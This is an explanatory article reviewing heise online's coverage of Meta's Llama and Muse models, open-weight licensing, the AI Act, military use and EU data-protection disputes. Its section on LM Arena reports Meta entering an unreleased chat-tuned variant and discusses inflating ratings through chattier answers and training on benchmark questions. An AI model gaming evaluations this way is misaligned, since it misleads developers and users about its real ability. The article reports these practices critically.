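# Eva-Maria Weiß's heise online coverage of Meta's AI: Llama, open weights and EU data

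## Weiß's reports on the Llama releases

Eva-Maria Weiß reports on artificial intelligence for heise online, a German technology news site. She covers Meta, among other companies. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and built Llama, a family of language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Meta let outsiders download its models, which its largest American competitors mostly did not. Weiß reported on the releases and on the argument over whether Meta could call the models "open source". She also followed Meta's plan to train AI on its European users' posts, and the long wait in the EU for its newer models and its assistant, Meta AI.

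heise online describes itself as one of the leading providers of German-language high-tech news, and it draws on the staff of the computer magazines c't and iX, among others. Its news items end with the writer's initials in brackets. Andreas Knobloch's *Muse Spark*, an April 2026 report on a newer Meta model, has his full name at the top and (akn) at the foot. The initials (emw) match Weiß's name and mark an item as hers. At least nine heise online reports on Meta's AI end with them:

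- July 2024: *Meta: Multimodal AI model not coming to the EU*, on a model that Meta withheld from Europe
- July 2024: *Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B*
- October 2024: *Open Source Initiative presents AI definition*, on a definition that Llama failed to meet
- November 2024: *Metas Llama is used for military purposes*, on China and the United States
- March 2025: *Meta AI launches in the EU*
- April 2025: *Llama 4: Meta releases new AI models*
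- April 2025: *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*
- November 2025: *Meta Chief Scientist LeCun Reportedly Planning Own Startup*
- November 2025: *Confirmed: Yann LeCun leaves Meta*

Some other heise online reports from 2025 may also be by Weiß. *Meta FAIR* describes Meta's research laboratory in Paris, where LeCun worked, and credits a photograph of him to "heise online / emw". *Meta publishes V-Jepa 2* credits a picture of the laboratory's robot dog to the same initials. These credits identify the photographer, who may not have written the reports. *Meta's head of AI*, which is about LeCun, ends with a notice that Meta had invited its author to the laboratory's anniversary celebration. The laboratory is relevant to Llama because LeCun's team there developed the first versions, as Weiß wrote in heise online when he left.

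Weiß writes in German. heise produces the English versions with technical assistance, and editors review them before publication. The translations are serviceable but sometimes odd. Her report on the arrival of Meta AI opens with a group chat in which somebody asks about the grammatical gender of Nutella, an old dispute among Germans, and the English version renders the question as "Is it called the or the Nutella?" Elsewhere, the translation leaves "MINT" in "MINT benchmarks" instead of using the English equivalent, STEM. The translations are therefore good evidence of what she reported but weaker evidence of her tone.

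### Llama 3.1: parameters, weights and training

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in three sizes, which Weiß reported in heise online as 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. A parameter, or weight, is a single number inside the model. To continue a text, a computer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It combines these numbers with the weights by multiplication and addition, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The program that does this arithmetic is short. Whether a model of a given design is good or useless depends almost entirely on the values of its weights.

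Training sets the values of the weights, which start out random. The training software takes a stretch of text, computes the model's probabilities for the next token, compares them with the token that actually follows, and shifts each weight very slightly to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. For the largest Llama 4 model, Meta used more than 30 trillion tokens and 32,000 graphics processors, according to the technical notes *Llama 4*. This long first stage is called pre-training. In a shorter second stage, post-training, developers train the text predictor to answer questions. They give it good answers to imitate, or score its answers and shift the weights toward the kind that scored well.

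Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which Meta let people download. The file's size depends on the parameter count. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the smallest Llama 3.1 takes up 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer can hold. The largest takes up 810 gigabytes and needs a server.

Weiß gave the model's context length, the amount of text it can take into account at one time, as 128,000 tokens. She compared this with the two million tokens that Google's Gemini offered to cloud customers, and noted that Gemini was a closed model. According to Meta, she wrote, Llama 3.1 could compete with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, in numerous tests. She also cited a blog post in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that developers could run the 405-billion-parameter model on their own machines at around half the cost of using GPT-4o.

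That figure compares the cost of running one's own hardware with the price a supplier charges. It can hold for a company that keeps expensive processors busy all day, but it won't hold for one that sends a few hundred requests. The figure also dates from July 2024. Both models are long out of date, and Meta has moved on to its Muse models.

Weiß also reported that Meta expected developers to use the large model to produce synthetic training data and for distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output of a large one and so gets some of its ability at a fraction of the running cost. This use became important for the next generation. She attributed the interest in synthetic data to a growing shortage of usable data, caused partly by legal limits and partly by larger models' need for more of it. Her statement that Llama 3.1 would not at first come to the EU is doubtful, because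 *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reported that this text-only family would be available there.

### Llama 4: a mixture of experts

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday, 5 April 2025. It also announced a very large model called Behemoth and a reasoning model. Fidelity's *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*, a Reuters report, quoted Meta's description of Scout and Maverick as "the best in their class for multimodality". Weiß explained in heise online that a multimodal model processes both text and images. She called the models open-weight because people could download what a model had learned but not all of the code or the training data.

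The larger technical change was in how the models used their weights. Llama 3.1 is a dense model, which uses all 405 billion of its weights to process every token, and this takes a lot of computation. Scout and Maverick are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. When a token reaches such a layer, a small network called a router scores each expert and sends the token to the one with the highest score. The others are not used for that token. The token also goes through a shared expert, which processes every token, and the layer adds the two results. The next layer of this kind has its own router, which computes new scores, so the same token may take a different path there.

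According to Meta's description of Maverick, quoted in the notes *Llama 4*, the model has layers with 128 routed experts and one shared expert. Each token passes through the shared expert and one of the routed experts. These layers alternate with ordinary dense layers.

Weiß's explanation of the mixture-of-experts principle is roughly right. She wrote that only the appropriate experts respond, depending on the type of question, and that this makes such a large model much more efficient. But the routers choose experts for each token, not for each question, so a single sentence passes through many experts. Any division of labour among the experts develops during training, and nobody assigns one to law and another to chemistry.

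Her parameter counts contain a plainer mistake. She gave Scout "16 experts, each with 17 billion parameters" and a total of 109 billion, but 16 times 17 billion is 272 billion. She gave Maverick 128 experts with 17 billion each and a total of 400 billion, but 128 times 17 billion is 2,176 billion, more than five times the stated total. The 17 billion figure is the number of active parameters, meaning all the weights used to process one token, not the size of each expert.

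| Model | Routed experts | Active parameters per token | Total parameters | Experts multiplied by active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 16 | 17 billion | 109 billion | 272 billion |
| Maverick | 128 | 17 billion | 400 billion | 2,176 billion |
| Behemoth | 16 | 288 billion | about 2,000 billion | 4,608 billion |

The multiplication gives too high a total because it counts the parameters that all tokens share once for every expert, although the model contains them only once. These shared parameters are a large part of the active parameters and consist of the dense layers, the shared expert and the attention layers.

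The published figures allow an estimate of an expert's size. Let *s* be the number of weights that every token uses, and *e* the number in one routed expert, added up over all layers. If Scout also sends each token through one routed expert, then *s* + *e* = 17 billion and *s* + 16*e* = 109 billion. Subtracting gives 15*e* = 92 billion, so an expert has about 6 billion weights and the common part about 11 billion. The same calculation for Maverick gives about 3 billion weights per expert and 14 billion in the common part. For Behemoth it gives roughly 114 billion and 174 billion, but these estimates are less exact because the total of 2 trillion is a round number.

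The slip makes Behemoth look smaller than Maverick. Weiß reported Zuckerberg's remark that Behemoth would be "huge" and then gave its size as 288 billion parameters with 16 experts, but that figure counts only the active parameters. In total, Behemoth was about five times as large as Maverick, which had 400 billion. The confusion was fairly common. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) described Behemoth as having 288 billion active parameters and, a few lines later, called it a "288-billion-parameter" model.

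Having fewer active than total parameters saves a mixture of experts computation but not memory. Scout uses 17 billion weights per token, about one twenty-fourth as many as the largest Llama 3.1, but all its experts have to be in memory because the router may pick any of them for the next token. Weiß reported Meta's statement that Scout fits on a single H100, the Nvidia processor then standard in AI data centres. This is true only of a compressed version, because an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and Scout's 109 billion weights need 218 at two bytes each. At half a byte per weight, the model shrinks to about 55 gigabytes, with some loss of precision. In a separate hands-on test, *LLMs from Meta*, heise online ran a compressed Llama 4 on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer, at around 29 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

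### How she handled Meta's claims

Nearly all the facts about a new model on its release day come from the company that made it, and Weiß usually made this clear in her wording. She wrote that Meta "describes" Scout's context length of 10 million tokens as leading, and that Behemoth "is said to" outdo OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in some science and mathematics tests. She also gave heise online's readers a general warning about benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which companies compare their models. Models sometimes learn the answers, she wrote, and a correct result need not come from correct reasoning.

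The warning applied well to Behemoth, since Meta had not released it and outsiders could not repeat the tests. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed the model first to June and then to "fall or later", after its engineers struggled to improve it substantially. Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

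Weiß sometimes repeated Meta's claims without attributing them. She wrote, for example, that Maverick could be operated more cheaply than Llama 3.3 70B, an earlier dense model. This is plausible for computation, since Maverick uses 17 billion weights per token against 70 billion, but Maverick needs more memory because it has 400 billion weights to store against 70 billion. A provider with thousands of simultaneous users can spread the cost of the memory and still save money, but someone running the model alone probably cannot. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* gave Meta's assumed cost for Maverick, 19 to 49 US cents per million tokens, and noted that the real cost depends on the infrastructure.

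Weiß's sharpest reservation was about Meta's claim of political bias in language models. Meta had written that it was "well known" that all leading language models have problems with bias, and that they had historically leaned left on debated political and social issues because of the training data available on the internet. Weiß quoted the passage and remarked that it was still open "how well known or confirmed this is". She then reported that, according to Meta, Llama 4 gave more balanced answers than Llama 3 and was comparable to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

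Weiß questioned whether Meta could present the leftward lean as settled knowledge. She did not write that the lean was imaginary or speculate about motives. Basic Thinking (2025), another German site, went much further. It wrote that the change would in practice probably amount to a shift to the right, that Meta was taking Grok as its model, and that Zuckerberg was currying favour with President Trump. Meta's sentence about Grok does not support all of this, because it compares results and does not mention aims. It is also weak evidence that Llama 4 is balanced, since matching Grok shows balance only if Grok itself is balanced, and Grok has a reputation for leaning toward its owner's views.

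### The LM Arena score

A few days after the release, Weiß published another report on Llama 4, about its score on LM Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types in a request, gets answers from two models and chooses the better one. From many such votes, the site calculates a rating for each model on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. If one model is rated *d* points above another, its expected share of the votes between them is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 10 points to just over 51 per cent.

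Meta's announcement gave Maverick an arena rating of 1417. Weiß reported in heise online that this was better than GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that Meta had entered a different version there, one "optimized for conversationality" that it had not released. Such tuning happens in post-training and changes the weights, so the rating did not apply to the weights developers could download.

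The technology site The Verge asked Meta for an explanation. Meta replied that it experimented with all sorts of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Weiß called the answer somewhat evasive.

Her headline, at least in English, flatly accuses Meta of cheating, but the article says only that it appears Meta "has cheated a little". Platformer's *Meta's Llama drama* was similarly cautious, describing the company as "seemingly caught gaming a key benchmark". Weiß also noted in Meta's favour that the arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". She objected that nothing indicated to readers that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Meta had not hidden the distinction completely, since The Decoder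 attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat configuration" in its report on the launch. But readers had to know what that phrase meant, and a company that uses a score to advertise a downloadable model should have obtained the score with that model.

Weiß wrote that it was unclear how much difference the tuning made. The released version of Maverick later ranked 32nd, far below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the tuning accounted for much of the original ranking.

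Weiß doubted the ranking in any case, arguing that arena performance was not a particularly meaningful benchmark because it depends on the people who judge the answers, and they can do so in completely different ways. Differences between voters are perhaps a smaller problem than the tastes most of them share, because the differences tend to cancel out over many thousands of votes. If most people prefer chatty, confident answers, a developer can raise a model's rating by making it chattier without making it more accurate. A version of Maverick tuned for conversation is well suited to exploiting this preference.

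Meta also faced a more serious accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on the test questions of other benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied it on X. Fortune (2026) recalled the episode when Meta released a newer model in July 2026, and quoted the denial by Al-Dahle, by then a former executive: "that's simply not true and we would never do that". Weiß reported the denial without taking a side. She pointed out that this charge comes up repeatedly, against other companies too. Developers train large models on whatever freely available text they can collect, which often includes common benchmarks, so test questions can end up in the training data without anybody planning it. She added that LeCun, Meta's own chief scientist, had criticised the fact that many AI results come from learned material rather than intelligence. The 32nd place has little bearing on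 this charge either way, because memorised answers help on a fixed list of questions, while visitors to the arena make up their own.

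## Is Llama open source? Weights, training data and licence limits

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Weiß wrote in heise online that the company was remaining true to its policy of publishing AI models as open source. In October 2024 she reported on a new definition of open source AI, which Llama did not meet. In an April 2025 article she called Llama 4 "open-weight" and used "open source" only when reporting Zuckerberg's views.

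Her later term is more accurate, because Llama is an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send in text and get answers back. The developer of an open-weight model lets people download the weights, run them on their own hardware and train them further. For a model to count as open source AI, its developer must also publish the code and enough information about the training data for others to build a comparable model, and must let everyone use the model for any purpose.

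### The definition and how Llama measures up

Programmers can read and change the source code of ordinary software, but a language model's weights are numbers produced by training. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves open source software licences, therefore had to decide what people need in order to modify a model. Version 1.0 of its definition of open source AI lists four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Developers must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data, all on terms the organisation approves.

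The European Open Source AI Index, an academic database, covers most of these points in its entry on Meta's model, *Llama 3.1*. The comparison is below.

| Requirement in version 1.0 | What Meta provides with Llama 3.1 | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, on approved terms | Weights to download, under Meta's own licence | Only in part |
| Complete code for processing data, training and running the model | Code for running the model | No |
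| Detailed information about the training data | Little more than that the data came from the web | No |
| Use for any purpose without permission | A permission rule for the largest companies and a list of banned uses | No |

Weiß wrote that AI must provide access to its training data to count as open source. Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition is less strict and requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That means a complete description of all the data, a list of the publicly available data and where to find it, and a list of the data available from third parties, including for a fee. BigDATAwire (2024) reported when the definition came out that it did not require the data itself.

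Her mistake is understandable, because the Open Source Initiative's own explanation goes further than its definition. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* requires developers to share data that the law allows them to pass on freely, and to disclose where to get data that is merely public or for sale. A detailed description is enough only for data that they cannot share, such as patient records.

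The organisation's stated reason for this compromise was that laws that permit training on data often forbid sharing it, so requiring all of it would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and exclude most medical AI. According to Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion*, critics replied that nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without its data. A company adapting a model to its own documents mostly needs the weights and some code, but a researcher who wants to know whether Meta trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, as its accusers claimed, would need to search the data.

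Llama fails on either reading because Meta has neither released the training data nor described it in the required detail. Volunteers who tested the definition before its release also found that Llama 2 did not pass, although the Open Source Initiative does not treat their results as certification. Five models did pass, including Google's T5 and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI.

### The licence

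Llama's licence would keep it from meeting the open source definition even if Meta published all its data and code. Weiß reported that providers need Meta's permission to offer Llama on platforms with more than 700 million monthly users, and that the definition does not allow this restriction. The rule dates from Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) called it a "little-noticed clause".

Weiß was right about the conflict, but the rule differs slightly from her description. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) counts the users of all products from a company and its affiliates, including those without Llama. It counts them only once, for the calendar month before the model's release. A company that grows past 700 million users a year later can therefore keep using that version without asking. It would need permission for a later version, because Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement*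 (2024) repeats the rule with a new release date. Meta may refuse permission at its sole discretion.

Very few companies have so many users, and several of those that do compete with Meta. The clause changes nothing for nearly everybody else, which may be why the "open source" label annoyed licensing specialists more than developers. Other terms affect more people. The Llama 2 licence barred developers from using the model to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence permits this, which makes distillation legal, but the name of any resulting model that is distributed must begin with "Llama". The licence also includes a policy on banned uses, and the Llama 4 version of that policy bars developers based in the EU from using the multimodal models.

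### Why the label matters under the AI Act

The Open Source Initiative can denounce a company for misusing the term "open source" but, as Weiß noted, it cannot punish one. Under the EU's AI Act, however, the term has legal consequences. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted the relevant passages in *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source*. The Act exempts AI systems released under a free and open source licence, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions or have certain transparency duties.

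A recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, sets out what openness means for general-purpose models such as Llama. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The recital does not list training data, so Meta's secrecy about Llama's data matters less here than under the Open Source Initiative's definition. The licence must also let people run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the model. It may require users to credit the developer or to pass the model on under similar terms. Llama's licence goes further by requiring large companies to get permission and banning some uses, so the case for exempting Llama looks weak.

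Weiß added that models with too high a risk have obligations even if they are open source. This affects the largest Llama 3.1 model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and such models lose the open source exemption. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token. With 405 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold regardless of the licence.

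Willison found it credible that Meta kept calling Llama open source partly because of these exemptions, though he had searched the Act with a language model and stressed that he was not a lawyer. The Act was probably not Meta's original reason, since the company was already calling Llama 2 open source in July 2023, a year before the Act was published. It may still have given Meta a reason to continue using the term.

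### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg published a defence of open models alongside Llama 3.1, which Weiß summarised in heise online. He argued that many companies do not want to depend on one supplier or send their data to its cloud. Open weights largely solve this, because a company that has them can keep its data in-house and go on running the model if the supplier raises its prices or closes down. The company is less independent legally, because it loses the licence and must delete the model if it breaks the terms or sues Meta for infringement over Llama. It also depends on Meta for a successor to the model.

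Zuckerberg wanted Llama to become an industry standard and compared its development with that of Linux, the open source operating system. He wrote that Meta could afford to give the models away because they were not its main source of income. That was true, but it also meant that Meta could stop doing so whenever its business plans changed.

The comparison with Linux is weaker on safety. Zuckerberg acknowledged that an AI model might give dangerous advice or even escape human control, but he argued that openness helps people stay in control because the system is transparent and many people are watching it. Linux users can read the code, find a faulty line and submit a correction. Outsiders can run Llama as often as they like, test it and measure what happens inside it, which is more than they can do with a closed model. But they cannot read 405 billion weights as they would read code, and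 they cannot see the data that shaped them. Even if they find a fault, Meta cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, which also makes it hard to remove personal data from a released model.

He argued that better systems can counter deliberate misuse, since large organisations with more computing power can keep smaller ones in check. He thought this already worked well on social media. His argument assumes that the bad actor is smaller than the defender and that the defender can see what is going on. Meta can see and delete posts on Facebook, but it cannot see what people do with Llama on their own computers.

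### ChatBIT and the ban on military use

In November 2024, Weiß reported in heise online that China was using Llama for military purposes, citing a Reuters report that also appeared in The Japan Times (2024). In a June paper, six Chinese researchers had described how they built a chatbot, ChatBIT, on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions.

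The Chinese military took Meta's weights and trained them further on 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. It did not have to pay for pre-training, which is the expensive part, because Meta had already done so.

Weiß's headline that Llama "is used for military purposes" in China and the United States overstates the evidence for China. Reuters wrote of "potential" military applications, and a research paper does not show that soldiers use the chatbot, ChatBIT. Weiß was more sceptical in the text, remarking that ChatBIT did not sound particularly powerful.

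Llama's usage policy bans its use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta responded to the Reuters report by saying that military use broke its terms, but within days it made an exception. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that American government agencies working on defence and national security, and the companies supporting them, could use Llama. Weiß cited his example of Oracle, which was using Llama to process aircraft maintenance documents. Clegg also mentioned that Scale AI was adapting the model for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is much closer to what the Chinese researchers had in mind.

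Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) still bans military use and does not include the exception for American agencies, so their permission presumably rests on separate agreements. Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which does not let a developer ban military use, whether for every army or only for some.

Weiß correctly concluded that Meta had no way of preventing China or other malicious actors from using Llama. Meta can end a licence and demand that the user delete the model, and Californian courts have jurisdiction over disputes under it. A company with customers and assets in the United States has reason to take that seriously, but a Chinese military institute does not, so the ban mainly restrains users who were inclined to obey it. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, likewise described enforcement as "a challenge".

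Some American politicians concluded that Meta should not release such models. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had called for a bill that could have effectively stopped American developers from releasing weights. CNAS conceded that people can strip the safety features from open models and that developers cannot monitor their use, but it opposed restrictions because the world might otherwise come to rely on Chinese models. William Hannas of Georgetown University doubted that anyone could keep China out. In the Reuters report, carried in Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, he cited the extensive collaboration between Chinese and American scientists, which a ban on downloads would not end.

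Clegg's argument was similar to that of CNAS. His post did not mention ChatBIT or offer a way to stop misuse. He argued that a global open standard for AI would probably emerge whether or not the United States took part, as had happened with Linux and Android, and that it should be American because China was racing to develop open models. Fortune (2024) read the post mainly as an attempt to present Meta's version of open source as the correct one. Weiß wrote in her summary that open source had helped the American military for decades "regardless of the OSI definition", but Clegg did not mention the definition, so this qualification seems to be hers.

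Clegg was right about China. By August 2026 Chinese open-weight models had come close to the best American ones, and a Chinese military laboratory no longer needed Llama. But China's progress also means that Meta's open Llama releases had not secured the American standard he hoped for.

### Muse: closed, then open again

In April 2026 Meta launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, and did not release its weights, as its licensees had reason to fear. A few days earlier a colleague of Weiß's who signs as (rah) had reported in heise online, citing the American news site Axios, that Meta would probably keep its most powerful models closed and release others. Knobloch wrote in heise online that Muse Spark, unlike its predecessors, would not be "entirely" open source. That wording was too generous, because Llama had never been entirely open source and Muse Spark was not open at all. Fortune (2026)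 more accurately described Muse Spark as primarily an in-house tool, at least for the moment.

Meta had cited safety concerns for withholding the weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). It partly reversed course on 10 August 2026 by releasing Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a PC with a single graphics card. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) put the model at 30 billion parameters and welcomed its Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Apache 2.0 is a standard open source licence with no user threshold and no list of banned uses. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quoted Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, who pointed out that the licence is truly open source but that Meta released only the weights, without the training data or code. Glimmer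 therefore removes only the licence restrictions, one of the two obstacles that kept Llama from being open source.

Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on the same day. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) summarised the essay's main argument, that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. This is in tension with Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that large organisations would keep bad actors in check because they had more power. He now objected that rival laboratories would shift power from individuals to large institutions. He could hold both views if he wanted institutions to have a smaller lead, but he would then have to explain how large a lead they need.

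He also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model on the market, which Meta did on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the promised model. It can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, but the version that does so must be compressed, because the model would need 1,632 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. People can run a model of this size without depending on suppliers, but only if they can afford the machines.

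Muse Spark Open, the larger model, comes with a new Muse Model License instead of Glimmer's licence. Its "limited commercial terms" allow "many developers" to use the model free of charge, which implies that others may not. Meta gave the model additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, but people can try to undo it by training the weights further. The notice on Mastodon for heise online's *Meta veröffentlicht Muse Spark Open und kooperiert dabei mit Apple* (2026), which names no author, calls the model "open-weight", as Weiß had called Llama 4.

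By then Meta already had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited security and performance as reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

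## Training on European users' posts: consent or objection

Weiß described Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' posts in one paragraph of her July 2024 article on the multimodal model that Meta kept out of the EU. She wrote that Meta had recently changed its terms of use worldwide so that it could freely use all public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, including photos, for AI training. Users in the EU could at first object. Data protection experts protested that such an opt-out broke local law, and Meta withdrew the changes, so "initially" no EU user data would go into the training.

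Her outline is right, and "initially" was justified, because Meta revived the plan nine months later. Two details are less exact. The document Meta had changed was its privacy policy, and Meta only postponed the training, at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which Weiß did not mention. The DPC is Meta's lead data protection authority because Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland. Weiß's colleagues who sign as (anw), (nie), (ds) and (mki) wrote heise online's reports on the complaints against the plan, the pause, the resumption and a threatened lawsuit.

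### Opt-in and opt-out under the GDPR

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies need one of six legal bases to process personal data. This dispute is about two of them, consent and legitimate interest. Consent, or opt-in, means the company must ask, and silence counts as refusal. Legitimate interest requires no permission, but the company must weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. noyb, a Viennese data protection organisation founded by the activist Max Schrems, gives the example of a bank's security camera. A thief would never consent to being filmed, but the bank may have a legitimate interest in filming him.

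People whose data a company uses on this basis can object, or opt out. Under Article 21, they must object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company may continue if it can show compelling reasons that override the objection. Meta's 2025 form, however, did not require users to give reasons.

The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters so much because many people never respond to such notices, and Meta can use their posts only under an opt-out. Facebook alone had 260.7 million monthly users in the EU in 2024, according to heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being*.

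### The three-step test

The national data protection authorities coordinate their work in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In September 2024 the DPC asked it when a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop an AI model. The answer, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), came on 17 December. It confirmed that legitimate interest can be a valid basis and set out a test with three steps, all of which a company must pass:

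1. The company has a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative.
2. The processing is necessary, meaning that it serves the purpose and that no less intrusive way of achieving it exists.
3. The interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest.

The third step depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect when they handed over their data. According to the Board, a sentence in a privacy policy does not by itself create such an expectation. If the balancing goes against a company, it can try to change the result by adding safeguards that the law does not already require, such as an unconditional opt-out before training starts.

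The test becomes difficult in a hypothetical case like this one. In 2013 a man in Bonn wrote a public Facebook post about visiting his neighbour, Karin Vogt, after her hip operation. Vogt has never had a Meta account.

Meta passes the first step if it wants the post for an assistant that writes natural German, since the EDPB lists a conversational agent as a possible legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show. The post may help a model learn how people in the Rhineland write, but Vogt's name doesn't help with that. The EDPB suggests replacing real names in training data with invented ones, which it says may be particularly suitable for language models.

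The post has been public for years, which counts in Meta's favour when interests are balanced. But hardly anybody in 2013 expected a chatbot to learn from such posts, and Vogt has no dealings with the company and may not know that the post exists. An opt-out protects the man who wrote the post, but Vogt has to rely on him to use it. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority, confirms that an objection does not cover posts and photos on other people's accounts. The authority advises asking the account holder to object, or requesting deletion. Meta has a separate form for people without an account, which requires more detailed information and supporting documents.

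Information about the operation is also health data, which falls under Article 9 of the GDPR. That article bans processing sensitive data except in listed cases, which do not include legitimate interest.

### noyb's complaints and Meta's replies

noyb filed its complaints on 6 June 2024, six months before the Board's opinion, in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. It asked the authorities for an urgent ban before the new privacy policy took effect on 26 June.

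noyb (2024) objected first that Meta had named no purpose. The policy referred to "artificial intelligence technology", which noyb called a means, not a purpose, since it could cover anything from a chatbot to, in Schrems's words, "a killer drone". Meta's emails to users were somewhat narrower, and one quoted in heise online's *AI training with user data* defined "AI at Meta" as the company's generative AI features and the models behind them. Meta became more specific in May 2025, when Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, took it to court in Cologne. There Meta described an assistant that would answer questions in chats, help to plan holidays, draft texts and generate images, all adapted to regional customs. That is a purpose in the Board's sense, so the objection lost much of its force, but it kept some because Meta also uses the data to train Llama,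 whose users choose their own purposes.

noyb also read the policy as permitting the use of private photos and other non-public data. Meta replied that it would use only what adults had posted publicly, and no private messages between users. According to a statement quoted in noyb's German complaint, it had told the DPC that it would use posts but not comments. The plan it announced in 2025 included comments.

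noyb argued that the European Court of Justice had already refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising, and that training AI was a broader use of the same data. Meta answered that training did not require consent and that Google and OpenAI had already used European data. Its privacy policy director, Stefano Fratta, wrote in a statement carried by ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* that models would not properly understand regional languages and cultures without public posts and comments.

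The EDPB's opinion later went against noyb's claim that only consent could make the training lawful, but it left room for the narrower claim that Meta's interests don't outweigh users' rights. The EDPB noted that in the advertising case, the Court of Justice had not ruled out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights when the processing was so extensive and so unexpected. Meta's reference to its competitors is a weak argument because it shows only that others had done the same.

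noyb's alternative was to ask. If only 10 per cent of users agreed, noyb argued in May 2025, Meta would have enough material to learn European languages. That would be about 26 million people on Facebook, which is probably plenty for German and less certainly so for Maltese or Estonian. Nor would an opt-in have helped Karin Vogt. Her neighbour can consent to the use of his own data but not of hers.

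The third complaint concerned the objection form, and noyb supported it with detailed evidence. Users who followed the link in Meta's email had to log in. The complainant then landed on the news feed and had to go back to the email and click the link again. The form asked for a country and an email address, both of which Meta already had, and for the user's personal reasons for objecting. noyb was less careful when it criticised the email's subject line for not mentioning AI, since the line it quoted ends with a reference to "KI bei Meta" (AI at Meta).

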